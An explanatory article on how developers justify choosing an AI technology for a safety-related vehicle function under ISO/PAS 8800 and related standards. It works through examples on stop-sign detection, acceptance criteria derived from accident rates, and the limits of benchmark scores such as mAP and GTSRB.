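# Justifying the choice of an AI technology for a safety-related function with benchmark evidence

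## What is claimed when the choice of an AI technology is justified?

A safety-related function is a part of a machine's behaviour on which somebody's physical safety depends, such as automatic emergency braking, a self-driving car's recognition of stop signs, or the shutdown of a reactor. For decades engineers have built such functions from hardware and software that follow a written specification, and safety standards have developed around that practice. In machine learning, by contrast, the engineer supplies examples and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the examples, so nobody writes the rule down. This makes machine learning attractive for tasks such as finding pedestrians in camera images, for which nobody has managed to write an adequate rule. It also makes it hard to demonstrate safety in the usual way, by checking the product against its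 specification.

A team has to choose a kind of AI before it can train a model, and this choice constrains its data collection, its computing hardware and much of its later safety work. The team therefore has to argue, with no finished model to test, that the chosen kind of AI could do the job safely. Much of the usual evidence consists of benchmark results, which are the scores of other developers' models on a fixed dataset with a fixed metric. The rest is analysis of what models of that kind can represent and learn. How strongly this evidence supports the choice depends on exactly what the team claims.

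### Methods, technologies and architectures

Engineers use the word "AI" for several different things they can choose. An AI method is the general way in which a system learns or reasons. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for Britain's nuclear regulator, distinguishes supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, every training input is labelled with the expected output. Unsupervised learning uses no labels. In reinforcement learning, the system searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. An AI technology is the family of models that carries out the method, such as decision trees or convolutional neural networks, which pass small pattern filters across an image. The model architecture is the internal structure of one model, such as its layers and their connections. The system architecture is everything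 arranged around the model, including sensors, monitors, other models and fallbacks.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example that includes all four, in which a car has to recognise traffic signs. The method is supervised learning, and the technology is the deep neural network. The model architecture is YOLO ("you only look once"), a detector that draws boxes round objects and names them. In the system architecture, a camera sends images to a pre-processing stage, which can reject any that are too dark or too noisy, and then to the detector. A database merges the detections with other information and passes the result to the component that determines how the car moves.

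Published usage does not always follow the division above. ISO, the international standards body, counts deep neural networks among "AI methods" in the scope statement of its road-vehicle specification, whereas the division above would make them a technology. In ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report for all industries, an AI technology is any technology "used to implement an AI model", which is broad enough to include the software on which the model runs. The distinction is still worth keeping because evidence about one object of choice does not settle the choice of another. A poor result for one YOLO detector may be due to its particular layers or training, and convolutional networks in general may still be adequate.

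### The requirement in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) explicitly requires a justification for the choice of AI technology. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO issues ahead of a full International Standard. This one applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, and it extends two older standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken chip or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers harm from a function that works as its developers built it but still isn't good enough, which is the more common problem with neural networks. For example, a detector that misses a sign in low sun has a performance insufficiency, a limitation that leads to wrong outputs under some conditions even though there is no fault to repair.

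Hawkins, who works on safety cases at the University of York and sits on the British committee that mirrors ISO's, lists the specification's requirements for the design phase. The developer must show why the chosen technologies and methods are "capable of fulfilling the AI safety requirements". A safety requirement here is a condition on the component's behaviour, such as detecting stop signs within a certain distance in a certain share of video frames. The developer must also allocate the safety requirements to components, define development and architectural measures that are sufficient to meet them, argue that those measures are effective, and examine how the development computer differs from the computer in the vehicle. So the choice of technology needs its own justification, separate from the argument for the measures and the tests of the finished model.

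ISO does not specify how strong that justification has to be. It explains that detailed requirements on process or product are not possible because applications vary widely and the state of the art changes quickly. The specification therefore concentrates on principles that each project can use to build its own argument.

The justification is useful only if "capable" means that the required performance is attainable with the data the project can collect, the training it can pay for and the computer it can fit in the vehicle. In a weaker sense, nearly every neural network is capable of nearly everything, because a large enough network can represent almost any mapping from inputs to outputs. But this does not make anyone safer if no training run will ever find the necessary weights.

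Hawkins's own example shows how little can pass for a justification. He chooses YOLO because this type of model has been used successfully in autonomous driving. He starts from a network previously used in an autonomous truck, reasoning that the two driving scenes are similar enough for the old weights to speed up the new training. He also notes that such detectors are hard to generalise to open-world conditions, and he applies two training techniques to counter this. But he gives no figure connecting the record of success with the safety requirements, so his argument before training amounts to saying that others have used YOLO successfully. This is forgivable in a short illustration, and Hawkins warns that the example does not address every requirement. He later tests the trained candidates against explicit thresholds.

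The text of the requirement may change. The catalogue of Serbia's standards institute, which tracks ISO projects, has listed ISO's specification as due for revision since 10 February 2026. ISO has since abandoned two early proposals for successor specifications, one of them on 16 March. On 7 October 2026 the same catalogue listed two newly registered projects, this time for full International Standards. They are *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Part 2*, on general requirements. Part 1 is to set the vocabulary for the whole series, which may end the confusion over methods and technologies. The German standards institute DIN also lists two companion reports that the ISO committee began in June 2026, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. Developers who have to justify a technology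 currently lack such worked examples and metrics.

### What other bodies ask for

The cross-industry report ISO/IEC TR 5469 addresses a different question, namely which existing means of assurance apply to a given use of AI. It sorts uses along two axes. One is the usage level, which depends on the role of the AI.

| Usage level | Role of the AI technology |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system, which can make automated decisions with it |
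| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system without automated decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | Serves only during development; the resulting function can make automated decisions |
| B2 | Serves only during development; the resulting function makes no automated decisions |
| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often it has to act |
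| D | Lies outside the safety function and, thanks to separation, has no effect on it |

The traffic-sign detector is a case of A1. ISO/PAS 8800 corresponds to levels A1, A2 and C.

The other axis is the technology class. Class I holds technology that developers can build and review under existing functional-safety standards. For Class II, those standards do not suffice, but developers can still identify the properties the technology needs and methods to achieve them. For Class III, they cannot do this. The class depends on the problem as well as the model. ISO/IEC explain that where a known scientific relationship connects the inputs with the outputs, a model can be transparent and sufficiently complete, and its developers can demonstrate compatibility with functional-safety requirements. This is hard to demonstrate where the phenomena are too complex for such a theory. The class does not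 establish whether the technology would perform well enough, since a small linear model may be easy to review but useless for detecting pedestrians.

TR 5469 contains only guidance. A successor, TS 22440, is being prepared in several parts, and Part 1 is to contain requirements, according to DIN's project entry *Artificial intelligence*. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

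Other documents emphasize recording the choice. AMLAS, a 2021 guide by Hawkins and colleagues to the assurance of machine learning in autonomous systems, has developers build the safety case as they work through the stages of a machine-learning project. In its model development log, which also appears in the traffic-sign example, the developer records the choice of model type and training approach, a justification for the choice, and the improvements in performance during training. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects applicants to document the selection of the model family in their plan for training the model. Under Annex IV of the EU AI Act, the technical documentation of high-risk systems includes the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions.

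A log of reasons helps a reviewer see what the team believed, but recording the reasons does not make them good. A reviewer can judge them only if they support a definite claim that could turn out to be false.

### The claim within an assurance argument

Safety engineers set out such claims in an assurance argument. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) adopt an ISO definition of an assurance argument as a reasoned, auditable artefact that supports a top-level claim and includes systematic arguments, the underlying evidence and explicit assumptions. They draw their argument as a tree in a graphical notation, where claims branch into narrower claims until each one is supported by evidence.

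The root claim, G1, is that the machine-learning function meets its safety requirements under stated assumptions about its surroundings and inputs. Five claims support it. G2 is that the safety requirements are complete and consistent, and G3 concerns the data for training and testing. G4 is that the selected technology and design are inherently capable of meeting the safety requirements. G5 concerns the performance of the trained model, and G6 concerns problems that emerge once the function is in use.

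The choice of technology falls under G4.1, a subclaim of G4. G4.1 is the claim that the machine-learning technology and the system design are inherently sufficient to fulfil the safety requirements. As evidence, Burton and Herd suggest analytical and empirical analysis, together with "reference to well-documented benchmarks for similar classes of tasks". They give no rule for how similar the tasks must be.

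Burton and Herd's G4.1 covers every property the model needs, not only accuracy. For example, they say the developer should choose a technology that is interpretable by design if the safety argument depends on people understanding how the model reaches its outputs. The choice also depends on how well the model's complexity matches the task. A model that is too simple misses relations in the data that matter for a hard task such as object detection, while one that is too complex fits noise in an easy task. Benchmarks that rank models by a single accuracy figure give no evidence about interpretability and little about this match.

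The remaining subclaims of G4 concern what the developer does after choosing the technology. G4.2 covers measures during development, such as tuning the training settings, avoiding overfitting, or adding an estimate of the model's own uncertainty. G4.3 covers measures in the system architecture that catch errors the model still makes, such as monitors and plausibility checks. G4.4 covers the tools and the hardware, because a network that performs well on a development machine can lose accuracy on a vehicle computer that calculates with lower precision, or after engineers remove some of its connections to save memory.

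There is some tension between G4.1 and G4.3. G4.1 claims that the technology is inherently sufficient, but Burton and Herd expect that in most realistic applications developers will not get the model's insufficiencies down to an acceptable level, which is why they include the architectural measures. The two claims are compatible if engineers decide beforehand how much of the vehicle's safety the model has to provide and how much the system around it will provide, and the developer judges the technology against the model's share. If nobody has fixed that share, G4.1 is too vague to be true or false.

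If G5 is true, G4.1 must also be true, because a model that meets the requirements proves that its technology can meet them. The converse does not hold, since poor data or careless training can produce a bad model from a suitable technology. Conclusive tests of the model would therefore make a separate argument for G4.1 unnecessary. However, Burton and Herd think that black-box testing, even on representative data, is unlikely to give enough confidence by itself, because networks can react differently to nearly identical inputs and because test data have gaps. An independent reason to expect success is therefore still of some use after training, since it makes a good test result less likely to be due to luck or a flaw in the test.

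Sometimes the need for a convincing safety case should decide the choice of technology. Burton and Herd cite 2021 work by Burton and colleagues on a simple function for which the developers had chosen a simple technology, a form of learning vector quantisation. This method classifies an input by comparing it with stored prototypes. The team could build a convincing safety case because it knew relevant properties of both the model and the environment with high certainty. For camera-based obstacle detection with deep networks, Burton and Herd report that people in the field still dispute whether anyone can make a convincing case. A weaker technology that is adequate for the task may therefore be easier to defend, even if it ranks lower on a leaderboard.

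### The claim written out

Stating the claim exactly requires two more terms, operating domain and acceptance criterion. The operating domain, called the operational design domain for road vehicles, is the set of conditions in which the system is to work. Adelard includes in it both the ranges of the input values and their distribution. Two regions may both have fog, but if one has it on five days a year and the other on eighty, a detector that is weak in fog would probably fail more often in the second. The acceptance criterion is the minimum probability at which a safety requirement counts as met. Engineers derive it from a tolerable rate of harm for the whole vehicle.

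Burton and Herd start from a safety contract. Write *i* for an input, *M*(*i*) for the model's output, *A* for the assumptions about the operating domain and the system, and *G* for the guarantee, meaning the conditions that the output must satisfy. The contract is then:

for every input *i*: if *A*(*i*) holds, then *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) holds.

No realistic perception model keeps this contract on every input. Burton and Herd therefore weaken it to a probability and compare that with the acceptance criterion *AC*:

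Pr[ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) | *A*(*i*) ] ≥ *AC*

The left-hand side is the total probability of the inputs for which both the assumptions and the guarantee hold, divided by the total probability of the inputs for which the assumptions hold. Each input counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the operating domain.

This is a condition on a model that already exists. When a team chooses a technology, the model is still unknown, and the claim takes a different form. Let *F* be the family of models, *D* the data that the project can obtain, and *B* its budget, including both the computation for training and the hardware in the vehicle. Let *R*(*F*, *D*, *B*) be the set of models in the family that the project could actually reach with that data and budget. The claim is:

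there is a model *M* in *R*(*F*, *D*, *B*) such that Pr[ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) | *A*(*i*) ] ≥ *AC*

The performance potential of the technology for the task is the highest probability that any model in *R* attains, and the claim is that this potential is at least *AC*. Because training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights, a cautious developer will count a model as reachable only if training dependably produces models of its quality.

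The claim "convolutional networks can do this" is true or false only once *D*, *B* and the other symbols have been specified. A developer can also make the claim easier to satisfy by changing these specifications, without improving the technology. Stricter assumptions, such as no driving in fog, remove hard inputs from the calculation, but the car then can't be used in fog. A looser guarantee, such as more tolerance in the position of a detected sign, has a similar effect and may move the danger elsewhere in the vehicle.

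The claim is that there is an adequate model, so one adequate model proves it, but a failed model does not refute it, because a better one may have been possible. When choosing the technology, the developer does not yet have a model and must reason from other people's models.

### From a benchmark score to the claim

A benchmark score is the value of a certain metric that another model *M*′, from the same family, reached on a certain set of test data. Four inferences lead from that score to the claim: from the metric to the guarantee, from the sample to a failure rate, from the benchmark data to the operating domain, and from the published model to the developer's own model. Each inference changes one thing and keeps the others fixed. The losses add up, so the claim can fail even when each loss looks small. Suppose that *AC* is 99% and that *M*′ fulfils the guarantee on 99.5% of the test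 images. If sampling error, the change of domain and the change of model could each lower this figure by 0.2 percentage points, the developer can count on only 98.9%, which is below *AC*.

Detection benchmarks usually report mean average precision, which combines missed objects, false detections and errors of position in one number. This number is not the probability that a requirement holds, and two detectors with equal scores can differ in how often they miss a stop sign. To infer a guarantee from the metric, the developer therefore has to establish what a given score implies for each requirement separately. Hawkins, who sets a minimum score for his detector, notes that the threshold itself needs a justification of this kind. Burton and Herd note more generally that developers often cannot measure the guarantee directly and instead measure other properties that they only hypothesise are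 related to it.

The next step is to infer a failure rate from the sample. Dividing the number of failures on a finite set of test inputs by the number of inputs gives what Burton and Herd call the estimated failure rate. Even if the model, the metric and the source of the data were all exactly right, the true rate could be higher than this estimate, especially when failures are rare and the sample is small. A confidence interval expresses this ordinary statistical uncertainty.

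A confidence interval on a benchmark failure rate does not show that the rate will hold in the operating domain. Counting failures gives every test input equal weight, but conditions may be more or less common on the road than in the test set. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test images show fog, and a detector fails on 1% of the clear images and 20% of the foggy ones. It makes 99 errors in clear weather and 20 in fog, a failure rate of 1.19%. If 10% of driving is in fog, its failure rate in operation is 2.9%. Reweighting the results easily corrects for this because fog is a known condition and the test set includes it, but developers cannot reweight for conditions that nobody has listed. Burton and Herd add that wide scrutiny of a public dataset can help with its completeness and integrity, but that a developer who relies on it for safety must still argue that its labels are sound and that it represents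 the target domain.

They grade such doubts on a four-level scale from Dow (2012). On the lower two levels, the uncertainty is about numbers and can be expressed with variances or confidence intervals. The third level concerns whether the evidence is complete and valid for its purpose, and the fourth whether anyone knows the structure that produces the outcomes. A benchmark with a million test images can be excellent evidence on the lower two levels and do almost nothing to resolve doubts on the upper two. Whether two tasks or two domains are similar is a question for the upper levels, where the developer has to rely increasingly on qualitative argument.

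The last inference, from the published model to the developer's own, does not arise when a finished product is tested. *M*′ had its own training data and budget, its team may have spent months tuning it, and it may have run on hardware that no car carries. The claim follows only if *R*(*F*, *D*, *B*) contains a model about as good as *M*′. A developer who can obtain the published weights and run them unchanged does not need this inference. But most projects retrain the network on their own classes of object or compress it for the vehicle's computer, and each change produces a different model, whose performance the benchmark never measured. Hawkins's traffic-sign detector, which starts from the weights of a truck's perception network, is one such model. The truck's record is a reason for optimism about the new detector, but how strong a reason depends on how much of the old network's ability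 survives the retraining.

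## What performance would the technology have to reach?

Benchmarks do not supply the acceptance criterion. To turn a tolerable rate of harm for the whole vehicle into a quantity that resembles a benchmark score, engineers need accident statistics, the design of the car and the timing of a single camera.

### From tolerable harm to a failure probability

The starting point is usually the record of human drivers. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) turns an ISO 21448 example for automatic emergency braking into a calculation. The hazard is that the car brakes for a nonexistent obstacle and is hit by the car behind. The example treats the risk as acceptable if false braking is no more frequent than rear-end collisions among human drivers. Engineers calculate the average distance per collision by dividing the distance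 that all vehicles in a market cover in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. If the distance were 500 billion kilometres and the number 100,000, the system could brake falsely at most once in 5 million kilometres. Engineers use a high estimate of the distance and a low estimate of the collisions, which makes the target stricter, and they can add a safety factor.

Even this target depends on judgement. It is too strict in that many false brakings harm nobody, and too lenient in that emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision that humans cause. Betschinske and colleagues also report that if engineers derive a target for self-driving cars in the same way, nobody can drive enough test kilometres to demonstrate that the cars meet it. Developers therefore have to divide the target among driving situations and components that they can examine separately.

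Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW did this for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. In their illustration, human drivers cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ such events per hour, and the system has to stay below that rate by a safety factor. For a brief situation, such as a slower car cutting in, they calculate the risk as a product:

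injury rate = *s* × *b* × *c* × *j*

Here *s* is how often the situation occurs per hour, *b* the probability that the system reacts wrongly, *c* the probability that a wrong reaction leads to a collision, and *j* the probability that the collision injures someone. The developer sets an injury budget for the situation and solves for *b*. Suppose the budget for cut-ins is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, a tenth of the human rate. If a car cuts in once every ten hours, half the wrong reactions lead to a collision, and one collision in a hundred causes a severe injury, then *b* can be at most 3 × 10⁻⁵, or three wrong reactions in 100,000 cut-ins.

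Werling and colleagues point out that the product is misleading when several factors depend on the same condition. Suppose a tenth of a car's cut-ins happen in rain. In dry weather, the car reacts wrongly with probability 0.001 and then collides with probability 0.2. In rain, the two probabilities are 0.02 and 0.6. Multiplying the averages gives 0.0007 collisions per cut-in, but calculating the dry and rainy cases separately and adding them gives 0.0014. A developer who used the averages would allow about twice the intended risk.

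### From missed signs to missed frames

Hawkins begins his stop-sign example with a similar vehicle-level figure, the permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, but gives no value for it. Dividing this figure by the expected number of stop signs in that distance gives the permitted probability of missing any one sign. For example, if the car is allowed to miss one sign per 1,000 miles and meets 200, this probability is 0.5%.

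The detector does not process signs, however, but video frames, and the same sign appears in many of them. The component that decides what the car does can wait until several frames agree. The system architect therefore has to specify how many detections per sign are enough, and how close the car may get before it has them, assuming a top speed and the worst braking performance on a bad road. From this analysis Hawkins obtains three safety requirements:

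- SR1: the component detects stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: where there is no stop sign, the component must not detect one, with a probability above 99% per frame.
- SR3: the detected position is within 1.2 metres of the true one.

SR1 no longer includes the quantity from which the derivation started. Suppose the car approaches each sign at an average of 10 metres per second and its camera takes ten frames per second, so that each sign appears in 80 frames over the last 80 metres. A detector that misses each sign in 4 of its 80 frames is correct in 95% of frames and still recognises every sign. Another detector that recognises 19 out of 20 signs in all 80 frames and the twentieth in none is also correct in 95% of frames, but it completely misses 10 of the 200 signs in 1,000 miles, ten times the number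 permitted in the example above.

A stricter rule in the decision component increases the number of signs that could be lost. If the component accepts a sign only after detections in more than half the frames, 40 missed frames are enough to lose it. Since SR1 allows an average of four missed frames per sign, up to one sign in ten could be lost.

SR1 is not enough, because errors in successive frames are not independent. A branch that hides the sign in one frame usually still hides it in the next. If the errors were independent, the probability of missing a sign in all 80 frames would be 0.05 to the power of 80, or about 1 in 10¹⁰⁴. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) notes that a safety requirement can limit the number of successive errors as well as their average rate. A developer could require that, for 99.5% of stop signs, the car detect the sign in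 enough frames while it still has time to brake. A benchmark of unconnected photographs cannot test this requirement, because it does not record a whole approach to each sign.

The same problem affects SR2. It is awkwardly worded, but it most likely means that the detector must report a false sign in fewer than 1% of frames. At ten frames per second, that allows almost six false reports a minute. These may be harmless if scattered, because the decision component can ignore a sign that appears in a single frame. But if an advertising board causes them all in succession, the car may brake.

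### One score for three requirements

Hawkins next replaces SR1, SR2 and SR3 with one requirement on the model, that its mean average precision (mAP) for stop signs be at least 0.90. To see what this leaves open, one has to know how the score works. A detector attaches a confidence value to every box it draws, and the developer chooses a threshold below which the system ignores boxes. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds at that threshold, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarises all the thresholds:

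AP = Σ (*R*ₙ − *R*ₙ₋₁) × *P*ₙ

where *R*ₙ and *P*ₙ are recall and precision at the *n*-th threshold. The mAP is the mean of this value over the object classes, so for stop signs alone the two are the same.

Suppose detector A finds 90% of the sign images without a single false detection, and misses the other 10% at every threshold. Its average precision is 0.90 × 1 = 0.90. Detector B can find every sign image, but at each threshold one in ten of its detections is false. Its average precision is 1 × 0.90 = 0.90. Both meet the model requirement, but detector A violates SR1, which requires 95%.

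No amount of test data would remove this gap. Precision cannot exceed 1, so average precision cannot exceed the highest recall that the detector reaches. A score of 0.90 therefore guarantees only that the detector reaches a recall of 0.90 at some threshold. Raising the required score to 0.95 would still not guarantee SR1 in the car, because the detector might reach the necessary recall only at a threshold so low that the car keeps stopping for advertising boards. The developer needs the recall and the rate of false detections at the threshold the car will use, but published rankings often omit both.

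The model also has to meet its requirement over a range of conditions. Hawkins lists four grades each of rain and fog, glare angles up to 60 degrees, three levels of surrounding light (normal, bright and dark), signs up to half obscured, and three levels of sign damage (none, minor and severe). Together these make 1,728 combinations, though some cannot occur in practice. Hawkins tests one of these conditions, fog, directly by adding artificial haze to images, and his selected model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. To use this result, the developer still has to establish what visibility in real fog, in metres, corresponds to that level.

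The translation is least accurate for SR3, because the detector's score measures position by overlap in the image. This score, intersection over union, is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.5 and 0.7 as the common minimum values for a correct detection. A sign 75 centimetres wide might appear 9.4 pixels wide in the camera image at a distance of 80 metres. If the predicted box is one pixel too narrow and one pixel too short, the overlap is still about 0.80, which passes at either minimum. But software that judges distance from the size of the box would place the sign almost 10 metres too far away. At 10 metres, the same sign is 75 pixels wide. A box that is 30 pixels too far to one side has an overlap of only 0.43 and fails, yet the sideways error on the road is 30 centimetres, well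 within SR3.

Hawkins recognises that overlap does not measure distance. He asks the developer to calculate distances from the video and show that an overlap too small for the mAP requirement also violates SR3. But safety depends on the converse, that every position error above 1.2 metres makes the overlap too small. The sign at 80 metres is a counterexample, because its overlap is large enough despite a position error above that limit. A map, a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) or a comparison of successive frames may correct the position, but then the evidence for SR3 has to come from tests of the whole system, including the correction.

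Some benchmarks do measure position in metres. In nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes, a detection counts as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of the true centre (0.5, 1, 2 or 4 metres). *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2022) reports results for nine detectors on nuScenes, scoring only the detection of cars. The table shows the average precision of one camera-based detector and one lidar-based detector.

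| Permitted position error | FCOS (camera) | REG1.6 (lidar) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.118 | 0.722 |
| 1 m | 0.372 | 0.837 |
| 2 m | 0.655 | 0.874 |
| 4 m | 0.804 | 0.889 |

With a tolerance of 4 metres, the camera detector looks slightly weaker than the lidar detector. At 1 metre, which is close to the tolerance in SR3, it scores less than half as high. The detectors are several years old and were tested on cars rather than stop signs, so the scores are weak evidence about a current project. But they show that a developer cannot judge a technology before fixing the position requirement.

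### Weighting errors by their danger

The scores so far count every missed object equally. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) studied pedestrian detectors whose average miss rate was about 22% at one confidence threshold. The detectors missed people standing with their legs together about 7 percentage points more often than people in mid-stride. They also missed people seen from the side more often than people facing towards or away from the car, and someone seen from the side is often crossing the road.

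Several groups have proposed scores that give dangerous errors more weight. Ceccarelli and Montecchi calculate a weight for each object from three quantities: its present distance from the car, the closest distance at which it would pass if both kept their velocities, and the time until then. Each quantity *x* yields a value of 1 − (*x*/*x*max)², or zero if *x* exceeds a chosen maximum. The weight is

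κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t)

where κ_d, κ_r and κ_t are the values for distance, closest approach and time. With maxima of 20 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds, a car that is 10 metres away and will pass at 5 metres in 4 seconds has values of 0.75, 0.94 and 0.75, and a weight of 0.996.

Safety-weighted recall is roughly the weight of the objects found divided by the weight of all objects. Suppose a scene contains that approaching car and nine distant ones with a weight of 0.1 each. A detector that misses one of the ten has an ordinary recall of 90% whichever it misses. Its weighted recall is 95% if it misses a distant car and 47% if it misses the approaching one. Ceccarelli and Montecchi weight precision in a similar way, so that false detections near the car's path lower it more, and combine the two into a "critical average precision".

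The resulting ranking of the nine detectors differed from the ordinary one for 567 of 1,500 choices of the three maxima with a position tolerance of 0.5 metres, and for 1,425 with 4 metres. But most of the detectors had similar scores. In a setting chosen for its large change in ranking, REG1.6 led another lidar detector by 0.722 to 0.717 on the ordinary score and trailed it by 0.7895 to 0.7903 on the weighted one. Another set of test scenes might reverse a gap of that size. At the 0.5-metre tolerance, the two camera detectors stayed in the last two places for every choice of maxima. So in this experiment the weights affected the choice between similar models much more than the choice between camera and lidar.

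A developer who adopts such a score also has to derive a new threshold for it. Weighted scores tend to be higher because distant objects are hard to detect and count for less. At the 4-metre tolerance, one lidar detector in the comparison scored 0.872 without weights and 0.920 with them, so the same outputs would miss a threshold of 0.90 before weighting and meet it afterwards.

More recent scores also account for the consequences of a collision. Gamerdinger and colleagues multiply the danger of each missed object by the likely severity of the injuries, which they estimate from accident data, and give the worst miss a weight of sixteen. In one simulated scene, a car approaches an intersection and fails to detect another car coming from the left. Over 28 frames, the safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. They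 report that the safety score and the ordinary scores agree in most scenes. They used simulated sensors with controlled errors, so their results show how the score behaves but do not rank real detectors.

The weights are also uncertain. In *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues tested how well existing danger measures identify critical pedestrians in simulated accidents. The best existing measure reached an F1 score of 0.39. Time to collision, the best-known measure, was nearly always right when it classed a pedestrian as critical, but it found only 3% of the critical ones. A new measure for pedestrians raised the F1 score to 0.57 but still missed more than half of the critical pedestrians. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, reached an F1 score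 of about 0.94 for all road users. However, the team chose the forest's decision threshold on the test data and computed the criticality labels by its own rules, since the field has no standard definition. A weighted score therefore needs its own justification before a safety argument can use it.

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead measures how much effort the car needs to avoid a collision after each perception error. This is closer to how engineers derive safety requirements, because they can compare the effort with what the brakes and tyres can deliver.

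### Who breaks the target down?

ISO/PAS 8800 applies once the AI component has its safety requirements. Werling and colleagues object that this presupposes the hardest step, which is using ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to convert the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the component. ISO 26262 relies on removing every error that developers identify, which is impossible for a perception system because it will always miss something. ISO 21448 calls for this conversion at Level 3 and above, but Werling and colleagues consider it vague about the method.

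The gap matters less when a human driver supervises the car. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system whose steering force is capped so that the driver can correct most of its errors. One failure in 1,000 hours may then be acceptable, and engineers can check that rate on the road without specifying an error rate for the camera. At Level 3 the driver is no longer available as an immediate fallback, so the components themselves have to be reliable enough.

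The proposed method is to model how errors spread through the system. Engineers list the hazardous situations and describe each component's expected errors with what the framework calls safety performance variables, such as the probability that a sensor misses a pedestrian. They estimate these variables and the remaining uncertainty from data. A simulation then draws large numbers of random situations and errors and calculates how often they lead to injury. If the injury rate is too high, a sensitivity analysis identifies which components the team should improve or measure more thoroughly.

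Evaluating components separately can reduce the amount of testing needed. For example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Allowing for the limited data, Werling and colleagues estimate their failure probabilities at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two sensors fail in the same encounter is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testing only the complete system's output would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to support the same estimate, a hundred times as many.

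Werling, who works at BMW, and his co-authors developed the method they describe, and they warn that their numbers are illustrative. They also acknowledge that no known procedure can guarantee a complete list of hazardous situations. The method is also difficult to use for choosing a technology, because it estimates error rates from measurements on components, and at this stage the component does not exist.

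The developer can still work backwards from the system's limit to the performance each sensor needs. In the cut-in example, the system may react wrongly in 3 of 100,000 cases. If missed detections are the only cause and the car relies on one camera, that camera may miss at most 3 of 100,000 cut-ins. With three equally good and independent sensors, of which two must agree, each may miss about 1 cut-in in 300, roughly a hundred times the rate allowed for the single camera. This higher rate is no longer acceptable if the sensors fail together. If spray from a lorry blinded two of them in 1 of 10,000 cut-ins, the system would exceed its limit more than threefold, however rarely each sensor failed at other times.

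## What can a benchmark score show, and how small a failure rate can it measure?

Once a team knows the performance it needs, it can look up what other developers have achieved. A published score shows that at least one model in a family reached a certain level on a particular dataset. This helps justify the choice of technology by showing that the benchmark's version of the task is feasible at that level for that family of models. How far the score supports broader claims depends on what the test contains and how many independent cases it has.

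### Traffic signs

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) covers part of the task in Hawkins's example. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues built it from about ten hours of video recorded by day on German roads in March, October and November 2010 (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012). They kept only signs that appeared in at least 30 frames, and took 30 evenly spaced frames of each. They also dropped every type of sign with fewer than nine examples, leaving 43 of 70 types. The benchmark has 51,840 images, 12,630 of them in the test set.

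Each GTSRB image shows a single sign with a narrow margin around it, and the model only has to name the sign's type. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher et al., 2025) distinguishes such recognition datasets from those that show whole street scenes, where the model must first find the sign. A GTSRB score is therefore no evidence that a detector would notice a stop sign. GTSRB also excludes rarer sign types and signs that the camera saw for less than 1.2 seconds, but a car has to recognise both.

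Stallkamp and colleagues measured human performance on the same images. They divided the test set among 32 people, who chose the right type for 98.84% of the images. The best of eight volunteers, selected beforehand, then classified the whole test set and got 99.22% right. The table compares both figures with the models in the 2011 competition and with the best entry on the organisers' leaderboard, Institut für Neuroinformatik's *Results*. The last column converts the percentages into numbers of images.

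| Classifier | Correct | Wrong images (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with three spatial transformers (later entry) | 99.71% | 37 |
| Committee of convolutional networks | 99.46% | 68 |
| Best human | 99.22% | 99 |
| Average human | 98.84% | 147 |
| Single multi-scale convolutional network | 98.31% | 213 |
| Random forest | 96.14% | 488 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 95.68% | 546 |

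Convolutional networks can classify cropped daytime images of German signs more accurately than people who see the same crops. Drivers have an easier task, because they watch the sign grow as they approach it and know what kind of road they are on. Stallkamp and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up did not reflect real traffic.

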